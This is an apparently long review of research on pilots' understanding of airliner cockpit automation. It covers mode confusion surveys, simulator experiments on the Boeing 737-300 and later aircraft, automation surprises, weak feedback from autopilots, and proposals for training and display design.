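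In the Bangalore crash, a search could have found the route into OPEN DESCENT, and perhaps the problem of switching off only one flight director, but it would not have predicted that two experienced pilots would discuss the mode for several seconds without mentioning their speed.

### Fewer modes, or fewer surprises between them

Sarter and Woods's most direct remedy is to "reduce the number and complexity of the modes". They explain that manufacturers instead add modes because customers want different functions and because the most precise or economical way to fly varies with the circumstances. Woods and colleagues add that software makes it easy to build one device for several markets by including every function that any of them needs. Each user then has to deal with the complexity of everyone else's work as well as their own.

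An airline comparing two aircraft can watch a salesperson demonstrate a new function in a minute, but the confusion the function causes may appear only years later, in an unusual situation. Andre and Degani warn purchasers as well as designers that adding functions can make a product less useful.

Sarter and Woods offer the remedy as a direction for design and report no trial of a cockpit with fewer modes. Removing a mode can also give pilots more work and more chances to make a mistake. Without an angle mode, A320 pilots would have to work out the descent rate themselves during a busy approach, as in the calculation above, and redo it whenever the wind changed their ground speed.

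Removing a transition can take less away from operators than removing a mode. If dialling a lower altitude during capture had left the throttles holding speed, A320 pilots could still have selected OPEN DESCENT by pulling the knob. The designers would have had to decide what the aircraft should do with the new target, but pilots would have had one fewer exception to remember.

The machine could also block an input that makes no sense or prompt the operator to confirm it. Sarter and Woods doubt that this works in general, because without information about what the operator intends, the machine would interrupt too often. Some inputs are easier to judge. The runway at Bangalore is about 2,900 feet above sea level, so a target altitude of 700 feet makes no sense for an aircraft on approach there. A check against the runway's elevation would have caught that entry, if the check pilot did make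 it. It would not have caught 3,300 feet a minute at Strasbourg, because that can be a sensible descent rate at a higher altitude.

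## What pilots did not understand about their automation

Accidents show what mode confusion can do to a crew, but not how many other pilots misunderstand the same system and land safely. To look for such misunderstandings among ordinary airline pilots, Sarter and Woods surveyed Boeing 737-300 pilots, watched crews train for the aircraft, and then designed a simulated flight to test what pilots knew.

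### Surprises in airline service

In 1986 and 1987, Wiener asked Boeing 757 pilots how far they agreed with statements about automation. Two statements concerned surprises and gaps in understanding, but the answers did not show what had surprised the pilots or which modes they found unclear. Sarter and Woods later put the same two statements to 737-300 pilots at one airline and also asked them to describe as many surprises they had experienced as they could. They sent the survey to 887 pilots and got 135 replies.

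| Pilots who agreed | "There are still things that happen that surprise me" | There are still modes and features I don't understand |
|---|---|---|
| 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft (Wiener) | about 55% | about 20% |
| All 737-300 pilots who replied | 67% | 45% |
| 737-300 pilots with under 1,200 hours on the aircraft | 79% | 51% |
| 737-300 pilots new to glass cockpits | 72% | 54% |
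| 737-300 pilots who had flown another glass cockpit | 42% | 11% |

Sarter and Woods say these ratings basically replicate Wiener's. The ratings for surprises do, but the share of pilots who admitted to not understanding some modes was more than twice as large as in Wiener's study. Inexperience probably explains much of the difference, since Wiener's figures leave out pilots in their first year. Pilots also became more confident with practice. 67% of those with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft rejected the statement that there were modes they did not understand, compared with 28% of those with fewer hours.

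The survey is poor evidence of how common surprises were, because only 15% of pilots replied, and those whom the automation had surprised had more reason to do so. About 90 pilots reported a surprise. If none of the 752 who did not reply had ever been surprised, the true share among all the pilots surveyed would be only about 10%, though that extreme is unlikely. The survey is much better evidence of what kinds of surprise occurred.

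Pilots sent in 54 reports about entering data. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same altitude restriction. A pilot who used the wrong format got the message "Invalid Entry" with no hint of the correct format. This often happened under time pressure, and in some cases it contributed to the aircraft breaking an altitude limit.

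The largest group of reports concerned vertical navigation, and 38 of these were about its logic. In 25 of those 38, pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not anticipate what the aircraft would do or explain it afterwards. Nine described the aircraft failing to start down at the top of descent, and four complained of abrupt manoeuvres.

Uncommanded mode changes accounted for 28 reports. Most involved vertical speed mode, which holds the rate of climb or descent the pilot has selected. If that rate is too steep for the aircraft to keep a safe speed, the automation changes to a mode that protects the speed. The rate of climb or descent can then change sharply even though neither pilot has touched anything.

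Nine pilots described data that did not carry over from one page of the computer to another. For example, a pilot might enter a lower speed during the cruise, but the descent page would keep the original, higher speed. At the top of descent, the pilot would expect the aircraft to slow down and find it accelerating.

The most troubling reports may be the six about leaving approach mode, because the problem arises close to the ground. In this mode the aircraft follows two radio beams to the runway, the localizer for the centreline and the glideslope for the descent path. One crew was following both when a controller suddenly asked them to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees left to keep their distance from other traffic. They tried to select altitude hold and heading select, the obvious modes to use, but neither would engage. The pilots had to turn off all the automatic flight systems to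 comply.

### Learning by recipe

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews during 15 simulator sessions of their training for the 737-300. In the early sessions, crews had trouble with basics such as finding the right page or entering data in the right format. These problems almost disappeared in later sessions, when crews' mistakes and questions were about how the parts of the flight management system (FMS) worked together. Many could carry out a task by following a "recipe" but couldn't say why it worked.

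Some pilots could explain how the automation worked but could not use what they knew. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttles do during take-off but be unable to apply this to an abandoned take-off. Educational psychologists call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite when asked but does not think of when it is needed.

Six of the ten crews paired a pilot who had flown a glass cockpit before with one who had not. The experienced pilot often had to wait while the other learned the basics, and the newcomer sometimes held back questions to avoid slowing the training. At the end of training, newcomers still had the most trouble with complex situations.

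### A flight designed to expose misunderstandings

Surveys depend on what pilots notice and remember, and a pilot who has never been in a situation cannot report being confused by it. Sarter and Woods therefore ran an experiment that put every pilot in the same difficult situations. Twenty airline pilots flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were about to finish training for it.

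Starting from the problems in the survey, Sarter and Woods worked with a flight instructor to find events in which a pilot who misunderstood the automation would act or answer differently from one who understood it. For example, a 737-300 pilot has to set a lower altitude on the mode control panel before engaging approach mode, or the aircraft will stay level. When the simulated controller cleared them for the approach, eight of the 20 pilots engaged the mode without lowering the altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

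The instructor sat in the other seat and also played the controller. During the climb he pulled on the control column, which switched the aircraft to a different vertical mode, and the participant had to say whether it would still level off at the selected altitude. An observer behind them triggered failures and recorded the participant's actions on a sheet that listed the possible courses of events. In quiet periods, while the simulation kept running, the researchers also asked about situations they could not stage.

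Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. But Sarter and Woods list seven tasks on which more than 14 pilots showed gaps in their understanding, including abandoning a take-off, leaving approach mode and explaining what happens when the glideslope signal is lost.

### Stopping at 40 knots

Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon it at about 40 knots with the automatic throttles on. The right answer depends on how these work during the take-off run:

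1. The pilot moves the thrust levers forward and presses a button to start the automatic throttles.
2. The automatic throttles push the levers on to take-off thrust, and the pilot's main display shows the label N1. If the pilot pulls the levers back, they move forward again.
3. At 64 knots the label changes to THR HOLD. The automatic throttles stop moving the levers, and the pilot can now position them by hand.

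A pilot who aborts a take-off at 70 knots can pull the thrust levers back, but at 40 knots the pilot also has to disconnect the automatic throttles, or the engines will return to take-off thrust during braking.

Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the levers back, use reverse thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttles. When the researchers asked whether they would also disconnect them, three realised that they had left out a step. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back "just in case". The other four pilots gave the right answer immediately, but one of them thought that disconnecting was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen if the throttles stayed connected.

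In Sarter and Woods's analysis, 13 pilots did not understand how the automatic throttles control the engines throughout the take-off, and three understood it but did not apply what they knew. The take-off therefore provides much more evidence of missing knowledge than of inert knowledge.

The pilots only described how they would abandon a take-off; they did not carry it out. The two unsure pilots argued afterwards that someone with a hand on the levers might feel them push forward and hold them back. Sarter and Woods doubt that pilots who did not expect the movement would react in time. The experiment cannot settle this, but knowing about the movement beforehand is clearly better than having to work it out during an emergency.

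The pilots also had trouble predicting which labels would show these changes. Only five expected both N1 and THR HOLD, twelve mentioned just one, and three could not name either.

### Getting out of an approach

Later in the flight, with the aircraft following the localizer and glideslope, the researchers asked how the pilot would leave approach mode if a controller wanted a different heading and altitude. Three methods work. The pilot can press the go-around buttons on the thrust levers, turn off the autopilot and both flight directors, or retune a navigation radio. The results section gives this breakdown:

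| Pilot's knowledge of the methods | Number of pilots |
|---|---|
| Knew all three | 3 |
| Knew two | 3 |
| Suggested at least one that works and at least one that does not | 7 |
| Knew none | 7 |

Six pilots thought pressing the approach button a second time would cancel the mode. Five would have selected another vertical mode, such as altitude hold, and four would have selected another steering mode. The crew in the survey had tried these last two methods, and neither had worked.

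Sarter and Woods say in their discussion that 14 pilots suggested at least one method that does not work, but the table shows seven. They do not explain the difference, though the counts would agree if the seven pilots who knew no valid method had also suggested wrong ones. By either count, 13 of the 20 pilots could name a method that works, and only six did so without adding one that fails. A pilot who knows both kinds of method may try the wrong one first, and in a real conflict with another aircraft there may be no time for a second attempt.

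### When an indication disappears

At about 3,000 feet on the final descent, the observer switched off the glideslope signal. The glideslope indicator and the flight director bars disappeared from the pilot's main display, but the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. A warning flag appeared only on a small standby instrument. Below 1,500 feet, the same failure would also have disconnected the autopilots.

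Some pilots took several minutes to notice the failure, although they were looking at the display. Sarter and Woods did not measure the delay precisely, but an aircraft descending at a typical 700 feet a minute reaches the ground from 3,000 feet in just over four minutes. Once they knew of the failure, 54% of pilots could state its consequences at that altitude. Only 15% knew what would happen below 1,500 feet, and 23% could answer neither question. These percentages cannot come from all 20 pilots, because 54% of 20 is not a whole number. They match 7, 2 and 3 pilots out of 13, so Sarter and Woods probably questioned only part of the group.

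### Why the gaps last

Sarter and Woods trace these results to two problems. Pilots had incomplete or faulty mental models of how the modes work and interact, and the displays gave weak feedback about what the automation was doing. The weak feedback made it harder for pilots to correct their mental models in daily work, and the faulty models made the displays harder to interpret.

Suppose a pilot believes that pressing the approach button again cancels approach mode. Controllers rarely ask a crew to break off an approach so late, so the belief may go untested for years. If a controller does ask and the button does nothing, the pilot can turn off all the automation and fly by hand. This solves the immediate problem but doesn't reveal why the button didn't cancel the mode.

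Pilots also avoid functions they do not understand. Many treated the keyboard and the mode control panel as separate systems, and switched to the panel when programming became too complicated. This is a sensible way to keep control in a busy moment, but pilots then get little practice with the functions they know least.

Sarter and Woods suspect that pilots are overconfident about how well they understand the automation. After the flight, one pilot told them, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods also note that the participants had more serious problems than the survey ratings would suggest. That comparison is weak, because different pilots answered the survey and the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases for the experiment. To measure overconfidence, researchers would have to ask people how much they know and then test the same people.

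The 14 experienced pilots did clearly better than the six newcomers on only three tasks. One was programming an intermediate descent, which five of the newcomers found difficult and none of the experienced pilots did. Five of the newcomers also forgot, at least once, to engage a mode that would follow a new target they had entered, compared with two of the experienced pilots.

Sarter and Woods add that newcomers tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the situation, but their figures only partly support this. Five of the six newcomers chose the programmed route for a turn at low altitude, although the panel was quicker. But most chose the simpler modes on the panel for a climb and an unplanned descent.

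### How much 20 pilots can show

Twenty pilots is a small sample, but some of the results are too lopsided to be due to chance. If the participants had been a random sample of 737-300 pilots, the 16 wrong answers about the take-off would suggest that between 56% and 94% of all such pilots would get it wrong (95% confidence interval). But they were paid volunteers who had answered a notice or whom the training department had approached, and it is hard to know whether this attracted the keenest pilots or those who most wanted practice.

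The simulator had working cockpit displays and controls but did not move, and participants could not fly it by hand close to the ground. These limitations probably matter little for questions about what each mode does, but they may matter more for the lost glideslope, since a second pilot also watches the instruments during a real approach.

Asking questions during the flight could have made the pilots look better or worse. Sarter and Woods criticise SAGAT, the method of freezing a simulation to ask questions, because a question can remind pilots of something they would not have thought of themselves. Their own questions reminded three pilots of the automatic throttles. But a pilot describing an action lacks the cues that come from performing it.

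A wrong answer does not always mean that a pilot has a faulty mental model. The researchers asked pilots when the automatic mode for abandoning a landing becomes available. Five pilots knew that it becomes available below 2,000 feet. Another eight knew that it depends on altitude but could not remember the figure, so their understanding was correct but incomplete. Seven either did not know or thought that it depended on reaching the glideslope.

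The percentages are also a poor measure of how much of the FMS pilots understood overall, because the researchers chose topics that had already caused trouble. Their narrower finding was that experienced pilots who handled routine flights well could lack knowledge they would need in an emergency.

### Whether later pilots knew more

The 737-300 cockpit was fairly new to many of these pilots, so their problems might have faded as airlines got used to it. *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, 1999) found attitudes close to those of a decade earlier, although the later pilots typically had more than twice as many hours on the aircraft. In autumn 1998, the researchers put 15 of Wiener's statements to pilots of the Boeing 757 and the closely related 767, and got 575 replies from 2,909 surveys. The later pilots were slightly more positive about automation, and those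 with more experience of it were more comfortable with it.

Hutchins and colleagues added their own statement, "I always consult the flight mode annunciator" (the labels that show the active modes). Several pilots disagreed but wrote in the margin that they knew they should. Pilots who do not read the labels miss a chance to find out when their mental model is wrong.

Pilots' attitudes to automation may improve even if their knowledge of it does not. A study by Wiener and two colleagues, published in Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Safety Digest* (1999), followed pilots at Continental Airlines through their move to the 757. Of 150 volunteers, 99 completed all three questionnaires, the last about a year after they had started flying the aircraft. Most had high morale and a positive view of both the automation and their training, but the questionnaires did not test whether they could abandon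 a take-off at 40 knots.

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe came closer to testing knowledge in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, published in 2015 or later. They gave airline pilots short descriptions of events in which the automation worked properly but surprised the crew, and asked for possible explanations. They used answers from 178 of the 202 pilots. Every pilot answered the question about the turn after take-off, and half answered each of the other questions.

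| Surprise | What explains it | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft flies through the localizer after a sharp turn | It cannot turn tightly enough, as could happen in manual flight | 83% |
| The aircraft ignores a new altitude and keeps climbing | It has begun altitude capture and does not respond to the new setting | 49% |
| The aircraft does not turn just after take-off | The automation does not allow turns below a certain height | 48% |
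| The aircraft does not join the approach to a new runway | Changing the runway has left a gap in the programmed route | 29% |
| The aircraft misses altitude restrictions in a programmed descent | The computer's path depends on the aircraft's position, speed and height | 21% |

Pilots did best when the problem was one they would also face flying by hand, worse when they had to remember a special rule, and worst when the cause lay in calculations the computer does not display. Vertical navigation, which caused many of the surprises in the 1992 survey, was again the hardest to understand.

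Performance was unrelated to flying experience or to where pilots had learned about automation. Captains averaged 9,435 hours in automated aircraft and first officers 2,080, but the captains were no better at explaining the events. Only eight pilots in the sample said they knew little or very little about automation, yet 61% of the pilots who tried to explain the missed altitude restrictions gave no acceptable explanation. This is better evidence of overconfidence than Sarter and Woods had, because the same pilots rated their knowledge and took the test.

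The percentages depend on the questions asked. The events did not necessarily apply to the aircraft each pilot was flying, and rules such as those for altitude capture differ between types. A pilot could therefore understand their own aircraft well and still fail to explain an event on another type. Explaining an event in writing also takes different skills from responding to it correctly in a cockpit.

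The evidence on how often pilots become confused is weaker. AVI-GO's *Automation Surprise*, a news summary, reports a survey by Joris Field in which 145 airline pilots experienced an average of two mode confusion events each per year. Vertical navigation was the main source. The pilots Hutchins and colleagues surveyed flew about 530 hours a year on their aircraft. At that rate, two events a year would be one every 265 hours, not counting any confusion the pilots never noticed.

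### What training can fix

The training that Sarter and Woods observed taught recipes for particular tasks, which quickly made pilots competent at routine flying. They recommend adding an overview of how the parts of the FMS interact, so that pilots can reason about situations no recipe covers. In their view, pilots should also practise in realistic scenarios, especially mode changes, because they tend not to apply facts they learned in isolation. Training should continue after pilots start flying the aircraft, so that they can try rarely used functions and discuss surprises from recent flights.

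Mauro and colleagues think pilots should be taught what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its targets are and what it does when it reaches or misses them. In vertical speed mode, for example, the automation controls the rate of climb or descent, and its target is the rate set on the panel. A pilot who also knows that the automation will change modes if the speed becomes unsafe can expect the change that surprised many pilots in the survey.

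Some of this teaching can be done in a classroom. Casner (2003) gave trainee professional pilots 18 hours of classroom instruction on the underlying principles of cockpit automation. Classroom teaching is much cheaper than simulator training, but by Sarter and Woods's account, it is also the most likely to leave people with knowledge they can recite but not use. Pilots would still need to practice applying the principles in a cockpit or simulator.

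Sarter and Woods did not test their recommendations. Mauro and colleagues found that performance was unrelated to the source of training, but this does not show that deeper training fails, because they compared pilots' existing training and did not try a new course. The case for deeper training is plausible but rests largely on the failures of shallower training.

Set procedures are also more useful than this diagnosis implies. The pilot who disconnected the automatic throttles without knowing why would have stopped the aircraft as safely as the three who understood. Drilling the procedure may be enough for an emergency that designers can foresee and that has only one correct response. Pilots need to understand the automation when no procedure fits or when they have to choose between several.

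Pilots cannot realistically be expected to understand their automation completely. Hutchins and colleagues say the full logic of the automatic flight system is probably too complex for even its engineers to understand easily, and the diagrams describing it can span dozens of pages. Pilots will always work with simplified mental models, so instructors have to decide which simplifications are safe. They can leave out a rarely used function for arriving at a set time with little harm, but omitting the 64-knot rule could matter a great deal.

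Pilots can also use ordinary flights to check their understanding of the automation. According to AVI-GO, guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration tells them to "stay in the loop by mentally flying the aircraft", which means anticipating each manoeuvre before the automation makes it. A wrong prediction then reveals a gap in knowledge during a routine flight instead of an emergency. This method works only if pilots can see afterwards which mode was active and why.

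Other problems in the survey call for different remedies. The airline could have prevented many of the 54 reports about data entry by using one version of the software, without any extra training. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which advised the American regulator, covered both equipment design and pilot training in its 29 findings. Instructors can teach pilots that the glideslope indicator disappears when its signal fails, but pilots still have to notice that it is missing during a busy approach.

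## Automation surprises and missing feedback

Pilots often discover that they have misunderstood the automation when the aircraft does something unexpected. Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings described such events in a 1997 handbook chapter, *Automation Surprises*. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) again defines an automation surprise as a situation in which the automatic flight system surprises the crew by what it does or fails to do.

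*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) gives an example from a Boeing 737-700 captain's report to NASA. The aircraft was turning to a heading of 325 degrees when it hit the wake of another aircraft. The turbulence switched the automation from heading select, the mode that would have ended the turn at 325 degrees, to control wheel steering. Neither pilot noticed the new mode label or saw the aircraft pass its heading. They found out when an air traffic controller corrected them, and by the end they had strayed about 70 degrees off course.

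An automation surprise begins when the crew misunderstand what the automation is set to do, either because someone has made a wrong input or because the mode has changed without a command. Some time later, the aircraft does something the crew did not expect. According to Woods and Sarter, crews generally discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays that show the automation's state. By then the aircraft has already flown past the top of descent or through its target altitude, and the crew have less time to recover.

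### What a surprise is not

Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise requires only a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens, and it can develop slowly. For example, an aircraft that stays level when it should be descending can surprise its pilots without startling them.

Equipment failures can cause automation surprises, but many happen while everything is working as designed. Pilots may not be able to tell which kind they are facing.

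Mode confusion can also occur without a surprise. In *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, Barshi (2024) discusses Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed off its route when a Soviet fighter shot it down in 1983. The aircraft had stayed in heading mode instead of changing to navigation mode, and Barshi thinks the pilots probably did not recognise this. He calls the event an automation surprise, but if the crew never realised that anything was wrong, they were not surprised, and their mode confusion went undiscovered. Surveys of pilots about automation surprises will miss all such cases.

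### Strong but silent

Woods and Sarter say that surprises are most likely when three things coincide: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's mental model has gaps, and the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. All three were probably present in the 737. The mode changed by itself, the crew did not expect turbulence to change it, and the only sign of the change was a label. Had any one factor been missing, the pilots would have had a better chance of stopping the turn in time. But Woods and Sarter drew the three factors from patterns in incidents and simulator studies, and they do not estimate how much each contributes.

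Woods and Sarter argue that as designers give a machine more authority and let it act for longer without instructions, they need to make its behaviour correspondingly easier to follow. They use the term observability for how easily people can extract meaning from the available data. A small label that changes from one abbreviation to another makes the data available, but its observability is low because the pilot has to look at the right moment, notice the difference and remember what the new abbreviation implies. Woods and Sarter judge a display by whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for.

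In 1998, Woods and Sarter described cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent". Dekker and Woods added "wrong" in their 2024 paper *Wrong, strong, and silent*, about systems with high autonomy and high authority that misbehave. Barshi reads the paper as a call for designers to stop making strong automation silent, since nobody can rule out every way it might be wrong. "Wrong" also covers cases between a breakdown and normal operation. For example, an autopilot that receives a false altitude from a faulty sensor may follow its program perfectly and still fly the aircraft into danger.

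### A colleague would have mentioned it

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, published in 1990, Norman (1989) blamed inappropriate feedback for accidents that were commonly attributed to too much automation. He asked readers to imagine a captain who hands control first to an autopilot and then to a first officer flying by hand. For the captain, the flying is automated in both cases. But a first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further to keep the wings level would probably say so and wonder aloud what was happening. The autopilot in a Boeing 747 that was gradually losing engine power gave no such hint before the aircraft dived 31,500 feet.

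Norman's other main case is a fuel leak on a three-engine aircraft. At 35,000 feet, the second officer told the captain that he was feeding all the engines from tank 2 but that the level in tank 3 was falling, and he didn't know why. This remark prompted the captain to send him to the cabin to look at the wing. The captain then noticed that the control wheel was cocked to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll because it was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been compensating for the lost fuel.

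The crew technically had the information, because the autopilot moved the wheel in front of them. Norman later took part in an informal re-creation of the leak in a NASA simulator, and the second officer again failed to notice the wheel moving, even though he had read the report of the original incident. This was a single trial, but it fits the distinction between available data and observability.

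A crash that involved no automation shows that people can leave each other uninformed too. In 1979, the first officer of a commuter aircraft approaching Cape Cod told the captain that they were too low and got no answer. The captain, who was also president of the airline and had recently hired the first officer, hardly ever answered such calls. This time he was incapacitated, and possibly already dead of a heart attack. In an earlier simulator study at United Airlines, captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew members needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

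Norman uses the crash as evidence that the problem is missing feedback rather than automation. The crash supports that claim, but it also makes the talkative first officer in his comparison look idealised, because the first officer at Cape Cod did speak up and the aircraft still crashed.

Norman attributed the missing feedback to how designers work. A device built to keep the wings level can do its job without informing anyone, so engineers treat feedback as secondary. Norman thought designers should either simplify automation or make it capable enough to report unusual conditions. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to do the second in general. Any competent programmer could write a warning for an autopilot that was turning the wheel unusually far, but the next incident would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly.

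### Can feedback help someone who is only watching?

The opposing view is that operators who have spent an hour watching will miss or misread whatever the designer displays. Bainbridge's doubts about vigilance support this view, as does the 1995 experiment on passive processing, in which people understood less under automation although it hid nothing from them. Berman and Dismukes (2010) observed airline crews on 60 flights and counted 899 deviations, of which 391 were in monitoring, or six or seven per flight on average. On one flight, the first officer left out a step in setting the pressurisation system, and neither pilot noticed that the system was configured incorrectly.

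Some pilots blame the way airlines use automation. According to Flight Safety Foundation, an audience member at an industry discussion complained that crews normally have to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing, yet must be ready to fly manually after any malfunction. Better displays would not improve crews' manual flying skills.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as feedback. Norman wanted the equivalent of a spoken remark, which reaches people who are looking elsewhere, rather than another gauge. Another report in *Autoflight Audit* shows the difference. The first officer of a DC-9 cruising at 34,000 feet was cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and accidentally knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb mode. Light turbulence masked the slow climb, and neither pilot noticed. The altitude alert went off at 34,250 feet, and the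 first officer disconnected the autopilot. The pilots returned to the right altitude after straying by about 300 feet.

The objection is therefore strong against displays that operators have to keep checking, but weaker against signals that interrupt them. Even an interruption cannot give operators who have been monitoring passively everything they lack. The DC-9 crew needed only to descend, but the crew with the fuel leak had to work out what was wrong, and a crew that takes over a badly unbalanced aircraft also has to fly it.

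### Do pilots notice when the mode changes?

Sarter and Woods had based their early conclusions on the Boeing 737-300. To find out whether newer designs had removed the problem, they collected accounts of surprises from Airbus A320 pilots, published in 1997, and then ran a simulation of a full flight. They report in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000) that mode errors and surprises still occurred. The more autonomous A320 also seemed to create more opportunities for errors of omission, in which pilots intervene too late or not at all.

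*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) tested whether pilots would notice an unexpected autopilot mode. Twelve pilots flew simulated approaches with the autopilot set to hold a descent angle. During one approach, an experimenter switched it to vertical speed mode, which produced the kind of steep descent that had preceded the crash near Strasbourg. Ten of the twelve did not detect the high descent rate before the aircraft was well off its path. Rosenkrans, probably describing the same experiment, gives the number as 11 of 12 and adds that the displays announced each mode change normally.

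Twelve pilots are too few for a precise estimate, but ten misses in twelve would be very unlikely if most pilots caught such changes promptly. The pilots had also chosen the correct mode themselves and had no reason to suspect that it would change.

On ordinary flights most mode changes are expected. Rosenkrans cites a 2004 paper by Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw of Boeing, which reported that pilots failed to detect 30 to 40% of the changes on the main display, although a green box appeared briefly around each new label. A pilot who knows that the aircraft is about to level off has little need to read the label that confirms it, which makes the figure less alarming. But an unwelcome change produces the same green box as a routine one, so a pilot who has learned to ignore the box will ignore it in both cases.

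Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight with several difficult events involving the automation. The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode labels. They often did not check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and often missed changes the automation made. Even when they looked at a label, they sometimes failed to work out what it meant for the flight.

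### Looking at a label without understanding it

*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the 747 study as evidence that operators may look directly at an indication without becoming aware of it or understanding it. They can also know about something without having looked at it, for instance because a colleague has read it out.

Even after looking at a label, a pilot can fail at any of Endsley's three levels. Boeing's research found that some pilots wrongly believed every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude targets from the programmed flight plan. Such a pilot could read the label aloud accurately and still expect the aircraft to level off at an altitude it will fly through.

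The US airlines' trade association advised pilots to scan the mode labels deliberately, and the Flight Safety Foundation recommended that they call out every mode change. Woods and Sarter doubt that telling pilots to look harder or make callouts works well in a changing environment. A callout at least makes one pilot read the label and gives the other a chance to object, but it can't help much if both share the same misconception.

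### How often surprises happen and what they cost

Simulator studies concentrate difficult events into an hour, so they do not show how common surprises are. Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots, and in their abstract they report an average of about three surprises per pilot per year. Surprises were more common among pilots who were less experienced, used more complex modes, or worked more than eight hours straight. Joris Field's survey, mentioned earlier, found two mode confusion events a year, which is reasonably close given that the surveys asked about slightly different things.

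*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) analyses the same Dutch answers. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one every 110 flights. In 90% of cases, the surprise did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude or an unsafe speed. Only one case involved damage to the aircraft. De Boer and Dekker estimate that each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

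For an airline with 1,000 pilots, that would be about 3,000 surprises and 330 reportable events a year, with some counted twice because both pilots described them. The consequences are therefore usually minor, but surprises are frequent enough that a few will coincide with bad weather, fatigue or low altitude. Woods and Sarter think expertise hides much of the problem. Crews avoid modes that have surprised them before, and airlines write policies to work around those modes, so poor design leads to few bad outcomes.

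According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a working group examined 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and observations from 9,165 normal flights between 2001 and 2009, and found weaknesses in crews' awareness of automation modes.

De Boer and Dekker also used the survey to choose between two explanations. In the first, by Parasuraman and Manzey, surprises come from complacency, which biases attention and leads to a loss of situation awareness. In the second, by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, pilots are constantly trying to make sense of a complicated situation, and a surprise is the moment when events stop fitting their current understanding. De Boer and Dekker conclude that their data fit the second explanation on three points:

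- Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said it had not changed their trust in the automation, whereas the complacency model predicts a considerable loss of trust.
- 89% of those who answered said they had noticed the surprise themselves, 7% credited an alerting system and 5% the other pilot.
- Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of cases, which De Boer and Dekker interpret as a misunderstanding of the system, because real malfunctions are rare.

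The survey settles the matter less firmly than the researchers suggest. Their statistical tests show that the answers were not spread evenly over the available options, which falls far short of showing that one theory is right. The pilots said "malfunction", and the researchers interpreted this as "misunderstanding". They may well be right, but their best evidence for the explanation they prefer is their own interpretation of an ambiguous answer.

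De Boer and Dekker also compare causes using percentages with different bases. They give excessive trust or complacency a share of only 12%, which is 38 of the 315 causes the pilots ticked. The figure for malfunctions is a share of the 180 surprises, and so, apparently, is the 19% for lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. On that basis, excessive trust or complacency rises to 21%, about as common as lack of knowledge, so the survey gives little reason to dismiss complacency.

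The 89% may be too high, because pilots probably remember best the surprises they caught themselves, a possible bias that De Boer and Dekker acknowledge. When one pilot points out a surprise to the other, the second pilot should remember it as something a colleague noticed. In a two-person cockpit, such cases should be much more common than 5%, unless the second pilot usually had not been surprised. The small share for alerting systems is more informative. If it is even roughly right, the equipment alerts pilots to very few of the surprises it causes.

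### Displays that show what comes next

Woods and Sarter argued that better displays should emphasise changes instead of only the current state, show what will happen next and when, and let pilots recognise an abnormal pattern without reading each item. The map display already makes this kind of recognition possible for the route across the ground, since a pilot can see at once that the programmed line goes the wrong way. Woods and Sarter wanted something similar for the vertical path, but warned that it would be much harder to design because that path also depends on time.

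Boeing researchers tried a larger redesign. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, steering and vertical control. The new design had seven, which also covered approach, landing and taxiing. It used words for what the aircraft was doing, such as CLIMB or LEFT TURN, instead of abbreviations whose rules pilots had to memorise. A preview line showed the effect of a target entered on the panel. A pilot who sees CLIMB when expecting to stay level can tell that something is wrong without knowing the mode's logic.

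This design is a promising way to address looking without understanding, but Rosenkrans reports no test of whether pilots caught more surprises with it. Plain words also omit some information. For example, a pilot could not tell from CLIMB whether the aircraft will stop at the altitude on the panel or at one in the flight plan, so the preview line may be the more important half of the design.

American rules that took effect in 2006 call for manufacturers to consider known sources of mode confusion. The accompanying guidance suggests making a newly engaged mode more conspicuous, for example by boxing and flashing its label for about ten seconds. Flashing may attract more attention than a box alone, but Boeing's pilots missed 30 to 40% of mode changes marked with a box, so a more conspicuous label is unlikely to be enough.

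### When to interrupt

Under the same guidance, a sound may be appropriate when the autopilot has been holding an unusual correction for a long time or is nearing the limit of what it can correct. Specialists call this "bark before bite". Such a sound resembles the remark Norman imagined a first officer making, and it could have warned the crew in both of his examples, the lost engine power and the leaking fuel, before the autopilot could no longer compensate.

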